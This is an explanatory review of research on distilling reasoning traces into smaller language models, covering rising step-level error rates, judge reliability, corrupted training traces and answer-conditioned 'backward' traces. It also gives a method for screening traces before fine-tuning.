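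The average trace had 2.4 wrong steps and 5.6 correct ones before distillation, and 3.2 of each afterwards. The error rate rose partly because the student wrote fewer correct steps. Pooling all the steps gives long traces more weight, so Jiang and colleagues also computed the change in error rate for each question. The average rise was 16.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.5 to 17.7.

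Even on the 784 questions that the original and distilled students both answered correctly, the distilled student's traces averaged more than two wrong steps. On the 207 questions that both got wrong, step error rose from 49.4% before distillation to 74.8% after. Correct answers and true steps still tend to occur together, but a correct answer from the distilled student is weaker evidence of true steps than one from the original.

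The two clinicians labelled the same 450 steps, 150 each from the original model, the distilled student and the teacher, without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. The researchers weighted the results to match the mix of steps in the full audit. Both clinicians found a gap of about 13 points, and most of the errors they marked were substantive medical falsehoods. They agreed with each other on 81.6% of the steps. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

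$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each clinician had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The reported kappa of 0.556 implies an expected agreement of about 0.59, so the clinicians achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance.

The two clinicians found nearly identical gaps, but both read the same steps, so their agreement does little to rule out sampling error. With a simple random sample of 150 steps per model, a gap of this size would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The researchers sampled by step type and by the judge's label, which may have narrowed the margin, but they give no interval for the clinicians' results.

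### How accuracy and errors can rise together

Majority voting explains much of the gain in accuracy. The average share of samples that chose the correct option rose by 4.7 points, half the rise in majority-vote accuracy. Jiang and colleagues ranked the correct option on each question by how many of the original model's 64 samples had chosen it.

| Rank of the correct option before distillation | Questions | Change in its share of samples | Vote became right | Vote became wrong | Rise in step error |
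|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | −2.2 points | 0 | 40 | 15.1 points |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 points | 123 | 0 | 19.3 points |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 points | 21 | 0 | 20.4 points |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 points | 8 | 0 | 23.0 points |
| Never sampled | 48 | +18.5 points | 7 | 0 | 14.0 points |

The student did get better at choosing among options it had already been sampling. Suppose 30 samples choose B, 22 choose the correct option D, and 12 choose something else, so B wins the vote. If training moves 18 samples to D, roughly the average gain where the correct option was runner-up, D wins with 40. The correct option had been runner-up in 123 of the 159 questions on which the vote became right. Any change to the model would turn some votes right and others wrong, but four times as many became right as became wrong, which random changes would be unlikely to produce.

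Answer scoring checks only the chosen letter, not the claims that lead to it. In one published example about the kidneys, the student model chose the correct option, D, both before and after distillation, and both times it wrote a step about option C. The original model's step was correct, but the distilled model's step equated an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. The judge and both clinicians marked the distilled model's step as wrong.

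Failing to dilute urine and failing to concentrate it are opposite faults. *Dysnatremias in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Arzhan, Lew and colleagues, 2021) reports that healthy kidneys can dilute urine to 50 milliosmoles per kilogram, a measure of dissolved particles, or concentrate it to 1,200. If a person has to excrete 600 milliosmoles a day, healthy kidneys can do so in anything from half a litre of urine to 12 litres, depending on how much the person drinks. Kidneys that cannot dilute urine below 300 can pass at most 2 litres. Someone who drinks much more than that retains water, which can lower the concentration of sodium in the blood, as *Pathophysiology, symptoms, outcomes, and evaluation of hyponatremia* explains. Kidneys that cannot concentrate urine above 300 have to pass at least 2 litres even when the person is short of water, which tends to raise the sodium concentration.

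The false step concerned an option that the student model rejected, so it did not lower the score. It could still mislead a medical student reading the explanation, or end up in another model's training data.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the distilled student was choosing an answer first and then writing claims to support it. They cut traces off after each step and measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answer letters. Before the first step, the original model assigned an average probability of 0.75 to its eventual answer, compared with 0.64 for the distilled student. The distilled student also settled on its answer slightly later. These results count against the idea that distillation made the student more likely to justify an answer it had already chosen, although it often favoured its eventual answer before writing anything.

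### Controls for style, length and the answer key

The judge might have penalised something other than false claims, such as the distilled student's writing style. To check, Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit on the first 500 questions, changing one part of the procedure each time. The last column averages the difference over questions.

| Version of the audit | Before | After | Average rise per question |
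|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit, 1,273 questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 16.1 points |
| Judge not shown the correct answer | 28.8% | 46.2% | 14.2 points |
| Steps rewritten in a different style | 26.1% | 47.7% | 18.6 points |
| Traces split into groups of sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% | 13.4 points |
| Traces split into equal runs of words | 59.1% | 77.3% | 15.2 points |
| Student retrained without answer-conditioned traces | 31.0% | 46.1% | 11.8 points |

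Hiding the correct answer from the judge made little difference overall, but it changed the results for steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis. With the answer visible, the error rate for these steps rose from 31.1% to 61.8%, the largest rise for any kind of step. With the answer hidden, it rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the average rise per question was no longer statistically significant. A judge given the answer may mark a reasonable hypothesis as wrong because it points to another diagnosis.

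For the style test, Kimi rewrote the original model's steps as prose and the distilled student's steps as a numbered outline. The gap did not shrink, so a preference for numbered lists cannot explain it. Kimi also checked that the rewrites preserved the content and judged the results, so the test is not fully independent.

Step length matters because a longer step contains more claims, and one false claim fails the whole step. When the researchers compared steps of similar length, the gap was 17.4 points. The gap also persisted when they split every trace by the same rule, although the longer segments raised both error rates.

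Without the answer-conditioned traces, the rise was about a quarter smaller than the 16.0 points on the same 500 questions. That is a large effect for 4.3% of the training data, but it comes from one training run with those traces and one without, so some of it could be chance. These traces also don't explain why a weaker teacher did less damage. A student trained on Qwen3-14B's traces had an error rate of 41.1%, even though 11.0% of those traces were answer-conditioned. The student's majority-vote accuracy also rose less, to 78.8%.

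Two smaller judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, also found a rise, but their results are much weaker evidence. With the instruction to ignore style, each found a pooled rise of about 8 points, but they left more than half of the steps unlabeled. If every uncertain step counts as correct, the rise shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan, but is still 18.1 points for Kimi, which was uncertain about fewer than one step in ten. Without the instruction on style, GLM's rise was 14.3 points, so confident phrasing seems to affect a judge that has not been told to ignore it.

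A reader could not easily have noticed the rise in errors from the tone of the traces. Words such as "may" and "likely" were only slightly more common after distillation than before. Steps with such words were wrong about 24 percentage points more often than steps without them, both before and after distillation, but the error rate rose for both kinds of step.

### Other students and other subjects

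| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step error before | Step error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6% | 59.4% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
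| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 | 53.4% | 57.4% | 65.5% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% | 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

The MedQA rows come from samples of 500 questions with one trace each. Step error also rose in the larger Qwen students, but by less. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, the student trained on MedQA produced more false claims without becoming more accurate. MedBullets5 has harder clinical cases, and its error rates are high partly because the researchers split its traces into longer segments.

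Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger arises when a short answer gives little evidence of whether a detailed explanation is true, and when the student model can imitate an expert's explanations but lacks some of the knowledge behind them. The results for the larger students fit this account if those models know more medicine. The results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations closely tied to the answer, also fit. The original model already answered 92.6% of these questions correctly, and the pooled error rate hardly changed after distillation.

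Mistral-7B started with far lower accuracy and a step error rate above 50%. The researchers argue that it still lacked basic skills that it could learn from the teacher, so both its answers and its steps improved. But the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of Mistral's steps after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps counted as wrong, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after. Mistral is therefore a convincing exception to the rise in errors, but the evidence that its steps improved is tentative.

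The explanation also came after the results, and the ARC-Challenge and MedQA experiments differ in other ways. The ARC-Challenge student trained on no answer-conditioned traces and at a higher learning rate. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, step error did rise, though by much less than in medicine. Jiang and colleagues do not count this as a replication because the teacher's error rate there, 8.8%, was higher than the original student's, so a student copying it could be expected to get worse.

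### How far to trust a model judge

Reviews of model judges in medicine support using them with caution. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 134 studies and finds moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though agreement varies widely by task, scoring rule and model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information from records, but 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another only slightly more on such complex tasks, at 0.57 to 0.73, so it is unrealistic to expect a judge to match one physician perfectly.

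A judge can also be reliable on one criterion and poor on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a judge and a medical student agreed on 84.8% of 355 reasoning steps, but they were rating how well each step matched the reference solution and contributed to the answer, not whether it was true.

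The clinicians in Jiang and colleagues' audit did check the relevant criterion. The researchers report how often the clinicians agreed with each other, but not how often either agreed with Kimi. A little algebra shows what the overall rates imply. Let $e$ be the true share of wrong steps, $s$ the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of correct steps that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share $se + f(1-e)$ of all steps. If $s$ and $f$ are the same before and after distillation, the measured rise is

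$$(s - f)\,(e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}})$$

Since $s - f$ cannot exceed 1, a judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of traces can't overstate a rise. But Kimi's gap was 17 points with headings and similar filler left out, as in the clinicians' sample, while the clinicians' gap was 13. Kimi may have been harsher on the distilled student's steps, the clinicians may have missed some errors, or the difference could be due to chance. The clinicians' 13 points is the more cautious estimate. The rise is more certain than the absolute rates, so the audit doesn't establish that half of the distilled student's steps are false.

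### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers in mathematics

Human graders have found a similar mismatch in competition mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solved olympiad-style problems, and mathematics graduate students checked the solutions in three rounds. On the 146 problems with a definite answer, 80.1% of the answers were correct, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. Of the 117 correct answers, 49.6% were soundly reasoned.

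| Source of the problems | Correct answers | Share of those with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 of 59 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 of 31 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 52 of 56 | 57.7% |

The graders failed any solution that contained even one logical gap or unjustified conclusion. Guessing, such as generalising from a few cases, was the main fault in 34.1% of the flawed solutions. A solver can find a correct number this way without being able to prove it, which is a different failure from stating a medical falsehood.

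Both models had gone through RL, so the results do not show what SFT does to a student model. They matter for distillation because R1 is a common teacher, and a filter on final answers would have kept all 117 solutions. The paper's table also implies that 42.3% of the correct answers sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a source of SFT data, have flawed reasoning. The paper's text gives the flawed share as 57.7%, but in the table that is the share with sound reasoning.

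The same study tested model judges on these solutions using the F1 score, which combines the share of rejected solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the judge rejects. QwQ-32B scored 52.9% when it judged whole solutions. Its score rose to 57.6% when it judged one step at a time, 66.7% when it was given a list of error types, and 74.3% with both changes. The best judge of whole solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83.3%. These scores are inflated because so many of the solutions are flawed. A judge that rejected every solution would score 75% on the 146 problems with definite answers.

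Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, did study students trained by SFT. Their student was an instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter version. They compared ordinary SFT with a version that gives each teacher token the weight

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}}{\pi_{\text{student}} + \pi_{\text{teacher}}}$$

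where each $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token. A token with a probability of 0.8 under the teacher and 0.2 under the student gets a weight of 0.2, so training puts less emphasis on text that the student would be unlikely to write.

The researchers then used GPT-5.4 mini to grade the traces for 200 problems that both students had answered correctly, 100 from MATH and 100 from the harder OlympiadBench. After ordinary SFT, 20% of the traces on MATH and 26% on OlympiadBench contained a substantive error. With the weighting, the shares were 7% and 11%.

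The grading scheme labels a right answer "correct but unreliable" if its trace contains a contradiction, a substantive error, a poor check of the result or a breakdown into repetition. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many traces received this label, but they do report that only 29% of the ordinary student's correct traces on MATH were labelled "clean and reliable", compared with 90% of the other student's. Much of the difference may come from the ordinary student's failure to stop after answering. On the same problems, 75% of its traces gave more than one final answer, while none of the other student's did.

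Zhang and colleagues did not grade the student's traces from before training, so their results cannot show whether SFT made the student's reasoning worse. The results do show that two students trained on the same teacher traces can reach the same correct answers with very different error rates in their steps.

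## How flaws in the training traces affect the student

A training trace can be flawed in three ways that do different damage to the student. It can contain wrong content, its steps can be out of order, or its writer may have known the answer in advance and worked backwards from it. The problem about 7 boxes of 12 pens gives an example of each:

- **Wrong content:** "10 × 7 = 60 and 2 × 7 = 14, so there are 74 pens."
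- **Broken order:** "Adding these gives 84. 2 × 7 = 14. 10 × 7 = 70."
- **Written backwards:** "There should be 84 pens. 12 × 7 = 84, so that is right."

A filter on final answers discards the trace that ends in 74 and keeps the other two. But in the experiments so far, wrong content has usually harmed the student less than other flaws have.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) separately tested the content of traces and the order of their steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with flawed traces. To test content, they used traces that ended in a wrong answer, or replaced digits in the correct traces with random ones. To test order, they had a Llama model divide each trace into steps wherever it backtracked, checked itself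 or changed direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the written solution after each trace intact.

| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
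| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on traces with wrong answers gave about three quarters of the benefit of training on correct ones. Most of the gap comes from three problems on AIME 2024. That test has only 30 problems, so missing three more lowers the score from 40% to 30% and takes 2.5 points off an average of four benchmarks.

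The frequency of correct digits in the traces helps explain the collapse between 70% and 100% of digits replaced. If a random digit from 0 to 9 replaces each original with probability 0.7, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A student that learned these frequencies would still rank the correct digit first wherever it could work out what the digit should be. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the student can learn only to write random digits.

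Shuffling all the steps in the training traces removed most of the benefit of training. The student still wrote long traces full of words such as "wait", but more than 92% of its responses opened with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Li and colleagues summed up their results in the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The version published that November, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), dropped the subtitle and says that training on incorrect content "still leads to significant performance gains". The milder wording fits the evidence better. A long trace with a wrong final answer may contain mostly correct steps. Shuffling also damages content, because a step may then use a result the trace has not yet derived. The student already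 solved 84.8% of the MATH problems before training, so it could ignore bad arithmetic while learning to search for longer. A model that has to learn the task itself from its traces, as the small iGSM models did, is less able to ignore such errors.

### Wrong traces before reinforcement learning

Wrong content also matters less than one might expect when RL follows SFT. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* used RL to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of eight kinds of puzzle. It then sampled new traces from these models, separated those with correct answers from those with wrong ones, and fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on one set or the other before running RL again. On all but one of the tasks that could be compared, the two sets changed the final accuracy in the same direction. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, a 7-billion-parameter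 student ended at 37.5% after SFT on one kind of trace and 40.5% after SFT on the other.

RL stalled when the researchers paired each puzzle with the trace and answer of a different one. The reward rose slightly, then stopped improving after 60 to 80 updates. Nothing in the target text depended on the question, whereas in the maze and iGSM experiments with swapped traces, each problem kept its correct answer, so the student could still learn something about the task. In one published example, the resulting model calculates 933, writes that this matches the problem, and then gives an expression that equals −1,377.

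Wrong steps can help the student if the trace later corrects them. One experiment used traces generated by search programs, each with a fixed number of wrong turns. In a Countdown trace with a target of 124, the solver reaches 200, subtracts 47 to get 153, rejects that step, then returns to 200 and subtracts 76. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces with one wrong turn scored 69.7% on Countdown, compared with 38.9% for traces with none and 32.4% for traces with three.

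The best number of wrong turns in a trace varied by task. On Arc-1D, where the solver infers the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, traces with no wrong turns worked best for all three student models. On Sudoku, traces with five wrong turns raised the 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 14.4% to 28.9%. The researchers conclude that harder tasks call for more backtracking. Three tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, and the Sudoku runs were unstable, since the same student scored 0% with either one or ten wrong turns.

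### Corrupting arithmetic in 361 ways

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) varied the wrong content much more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with no instruction training, as the student and took problems from GSM8K. To find realistic mistakes, they trained the model with a little SFT and GRPO, collected 601 traces with wrong answers and sorted the errors by hand. Six types of error covered 93.5% of the traces.

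A program then inserted these errors into correct GSM8K solutions and recalculated every later step that depended on the change. In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18.

| Error type | Altered step | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 15.626 |
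| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 |
| Wrong operator | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Wrong operand | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

Misra and colleagues placed the error in either the first or the last equation and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the training examples, in steps of 10%. They also varied whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. Six error types, two positions, three combinations and ten proportions make 360 configurations, and the uncorrupted data bring the total to 361. After SFT on each configuration, they ran GRPO on the original GSM8K problems with correct reference answers.

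The accuracies below are pass@2.

| SFT data | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.00% |
| Original GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Fully corrupted solutions (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight correct sums | | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | | 69.30% |

Accuracy after SFT fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples grew, but GRPO brought every configuration back to about the same level. After SFT, the worst configuration had almost no correct answers and was 43.57 points below the uncorrupted one. After GRPO, it was only 1.83 points below.

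The drop in scores after SFT is partly due to the scoring program, which read only the number after a "####" marker at the end of the response. Scores fell most after training on correct traces with wrong final answers, and least after training on traces with false steps but correct final answers. A student that has learned to work correctly and then write a different number scores zero, but RL may only have to fix its last line.

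The last two rows of the table come from a more extreme test. Misra and colleagues replaced the GSM8K solutions with three-line traces, each about a single addition. In one, the sum of 655 + 115 is given as 26. SFT on eight such examples, followed by GRPO, led to higher accuracy than SFT on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions. They conclude that the model learns the form of a response during SFT and finds the reasoning to use in it during RL. They suggest that longer training on detailed solutions narrowed the range of methods the model tried during RL.

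The 60.93% for eight correct sums is an outlier, so it is not good evidence that wrong sums teach better than correct ones. Across the six dataset sizes, from 8 to 256 examples, students trained on wrong sums were never more than 1.06 points behind those trained on correct sums after GRPO. The best score with correct sums was 69.82%.

GRPO alone also scored low partly because its traces were poorly formatted, and the program gave no credit for an answer without the marker. With 32 attempts per problem, GRPO alone reached 80.1%, and no other starting point led it by 10 points or more. The model could therefore already solve most of the problems some of the time, and a few examples of the format made it succeed far more often. Most of the vision-language students that SFT had harmed before RL could already follow instructions, so they had less to gain from such examples.

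Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO, at any number of samples from 1 to 32. GRPO brought nearly all the corrupted configurations to within a couple of points of one another, which left very little variation to predict. Their result therefore does not necessarily conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that pass@64 after SFT predicts the result of RL.

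### Whether the recovered reasoning is sound

Misra and colleagues say in their title that RL restores reasoning, but they measured only answers and did not check the traces after GRPO. They could have checked them in part. GSM8K solutions put each calculation between double angle brackets, so the program that inserted the errors could also have counted false equations in the student's output. That would catch 6 × 2 = 10 but not a correct calculation that the problem does not call for.

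Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, examined traces from a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after GRPO on GSM8K. They asked GPT-4o to translate each response into formal logic and flag false premises, false rules, arithmetic mistakes and formatting errors. On problems that the model solved only after RL, about 85% of the traces had no flagged error. On problems it had also solved before RL, the share rose to as much as 96%.

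These figures suggest most of the new correct answers came with reasonable steps, but the judge was poor. It agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set in which half the responses had no error, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 50%. Samineni and colleagues also caution that a trace without local errors may still fail as a whole argument. Multi-step arithmetic is hard to get right by accident, so the recovered models probably reason correctly on many GSM8K problems, though the accuracy of about 60% does not establish how many.

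### Traces written backwards from the answer

The answer-conditioned traces, which made up a small part of the medical training data, were written backwards from the answer. Showing a model the answer to a problem it cannot solve goes back at least to the self-taught reasoner method of 2022.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of showing a model the correct answer when it writes training traces. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for a trace that arrives at it. They kept only correct traces and used the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced one. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B in the same way, one on each set of traces.

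| Test | Student trained on answer-blind traces | Student trained on answer-conditioned traces | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, all levels | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 89.8% | 70.9% | 18.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
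| MMLU subset (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

The scores are averages over three training runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Training on answer-blind traces did not measurably improve that score, and training on answer-conditioned traces lowered it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model with more room to improve, rose from 79.6% to 89.7% with answer-blind traces but only to 82.4% with answer-conditioned ones.

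Shorter training traces do not explain the loss. Answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and kept the correct answer. The student trained on these shortened traces still scored 95.0%. Answer-conditioned traces also hurt students that had not written them. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when trained on such traces from a Nemotron model and 10.2 points when trained on those from a GLM model.

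Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a similar effect when the model writing the traces saw a full solution instead of just the answer. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct responses. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.79% to 51.04% when it had written the responses without help, and to 20.21% when it had written them with the solution in view.

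Kim and colleagues blame the loss of expressed doubt, because words such as "wait" and "maybe" had almost vanished from the guided responses. But these responses were only about a sixth as long, and the comparison did not control for length. Deleting such words may not be enough to cause the damage. When Li and colleagues removed every sentence with a reflective keyword from their training traces, average accuracy was only 3.3 points lower than with the full traces.

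The lack of harm on multiple-choice tests fits Lee and colleagues' view that the damage is limited to tasks where the student has to derive an answer. But many GPQA questions are hard science problems that require a derivation, and the study does not test this explanation directly. Unchanged accuracy also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning steps, as the medical results showed.

### How backward traces do their damage

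An answer-conditioned trace tends to announce its conclusion early. To measure this, Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate (AFR) of a set of traces $C$ as

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2\big]$$

Here $\text{pos}(c)$ is the position at which the correct answer first appears in trace $c$, as a fraction of the trace's length. The bracket equals 1 if the answer first appears in the first fifth of the trace and 0 otherwise. If a trace is 20,000 characters long and the answer first appears after 3,000, its position is 0.15 and the trace counts as answer-first. The rate was 47.4% for the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% for the answer-blind ones. The answer-blind rate is well above zero because a number such as 2 can appear early by coincidence, and a model may solve an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the trace checking.

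An early answer is harmful, perhaps because SFT trains the student to predict it before doing any working. Suppose a trace begins "There should be 84 pens." The writer copied 84 from its prompt, but the student sees only the question. The student can answer 7 × 12 immediately, but on an olympiad problem it can only guess, and the rest of the trace then trains it to argue for the number it has already written. This would explain why early answers do no harm on the easiest MATH problems and the most harm on AIME.

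To see whether the early answers were responsible, the researchers divided the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth and 497 that did not. They trained a student on each group, and two more on the answer-blind traces for the same problems to control for differences between the two sets of problems.

| Problems | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Loss (points) |
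|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an early answer | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| Those with a late or no answer | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

The difference between the two losses is 21.2 points, or 16.9 when averaged over three runs. Deleting the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the trace, raised the early group's accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%. Two other runs with the uncut traces scored 66.0% and 71.8%, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller. The other group lost 8.6 points, so filtering out early answers recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

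The wording of the request mattered more than whether the answer was visible. In further tests the writer always saw the answer, but the instruction changed:

| Instruction to the writer | Loss on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Write a trace that arrives at the answer | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution first and state the answer only at the end | 4.3 |
| Neutral, "final-check" version | 1.3 |
| Neutral, "out-of-band" version | 0.7 |

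A writer that sees the answer but still works the problem out may therefore produce usable traces. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports that training on backward traces from a specially trained writer improved coding more than training on the teacher's own traces. However, this result comes from one run per setting, and the paper promotes a data service.

The student trained on answer-conditioned traces carried the habit of stating its answer early over to new problems. On MATH-500, without being shown the answer, it stated its own final answer in the first fifth of 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Among problems that both students and the original model solved, the gap was still 9.4 points. Part of the gap arises because the answer-conditioned student wrote about 29% more text, so an answer stated after the same number of words falls earlier as a fraction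 of the trace. That student also failed to reach any answer within the limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other. It wrote longer traces despite training on shorter ones, apparently because it had seen few examples of finding an answer that wasn't already known.

Random errors in content do not all push the student towards the same behaviour. A wrong sum in one trace conflicts with correct sums in others and with what the student learned before. Answer-conditioned traces all repeat one habit, and each would pass a correctness filter. The studies are not fully comparable because Misra and colleagues ran RL after SFT and Lee and colleagues did not, so it is unknown whether GRPO would also repair the damage from backward traces.

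### Screening traces before training

A developer can measure the answer-first rate before spending anything on fine-tuning:

1. Have the teacher write traces for a small set of problems without seeing the answers.
2. Have it write traces for the same problems under the prompt that shows the answers.
3. Keep the problems for which both versions end correctly.
4. Compute the answer-first rate of each set and subtract the answer-blind rate from the other.

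The subtraction matters because the answers to some problems tend to appear early in any trace. Lee and colleagues compared this difference with the eventual loss in eight models, each trained on its own traces.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | Loss on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 7.3 |
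| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 29.2 |

The correlation between the answer-first rate and lost accuracy is 0.96. A straight line through these points has a slope of about 1.06, so each additional point in the answer-first rate goes with roughly one more point of lost accuracy. For four of the models, the researchers recorded a prediction before evaluating the fine-tuned versions. They predicted a loss of 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and observed 17.6. Their largest error was for Qwen3-1.7B, where they predicted a loss of 24.4 points and observed 29.8.

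The correlation is based on only eight models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The researchers excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its fine-tuned versions collapsed into repetition and scored below 5%, which made the comparison meaningless. Phi-4-reasoning had the largest rise, at 45.5 points, so without it there is no evidence that the method works for rises much above 27 points.

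A low answer-first rate can also be misleading if the writer has merely learned to hide the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer $A$ steers each token of a trace $R$ written for a question $Q$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

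The entropy $H$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If the answer makes the next token much easier to predict, the difference in entropy is large and the trace depends heavily on the answer.

When Peng and colleagues told the writer not to reveal the answer until the end, the overlap in wording between trace and answer fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2 on their scale, but the dependence measured by the formula rose from 47.5 to 52.5. The derive-first prompt, which reduced the loss to 4.3 points, gives a similar instruction, so some of the remaining loss may come from dependence that the answer-first rate cannot detect. However, their training data was general chat questions with long reference responses, so the result may not apply to mathematics problems with a single number as the answer.

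Leaving the answer out of the prompt avoids these difficulties, but the developer then gets no traces for problems that the teacher cannot solve. Lee and colleagues tested whether traces for such problems would help the student. They gave the answer in the prompt only for problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, and added the resulting traces to the training set, where they made up 45.8% of the enlarged total. The student scored 91.2% on MATH-500, compared with 95.2% when it trained only on traces generated without the answer.

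## Reflection that does not correct mistakes

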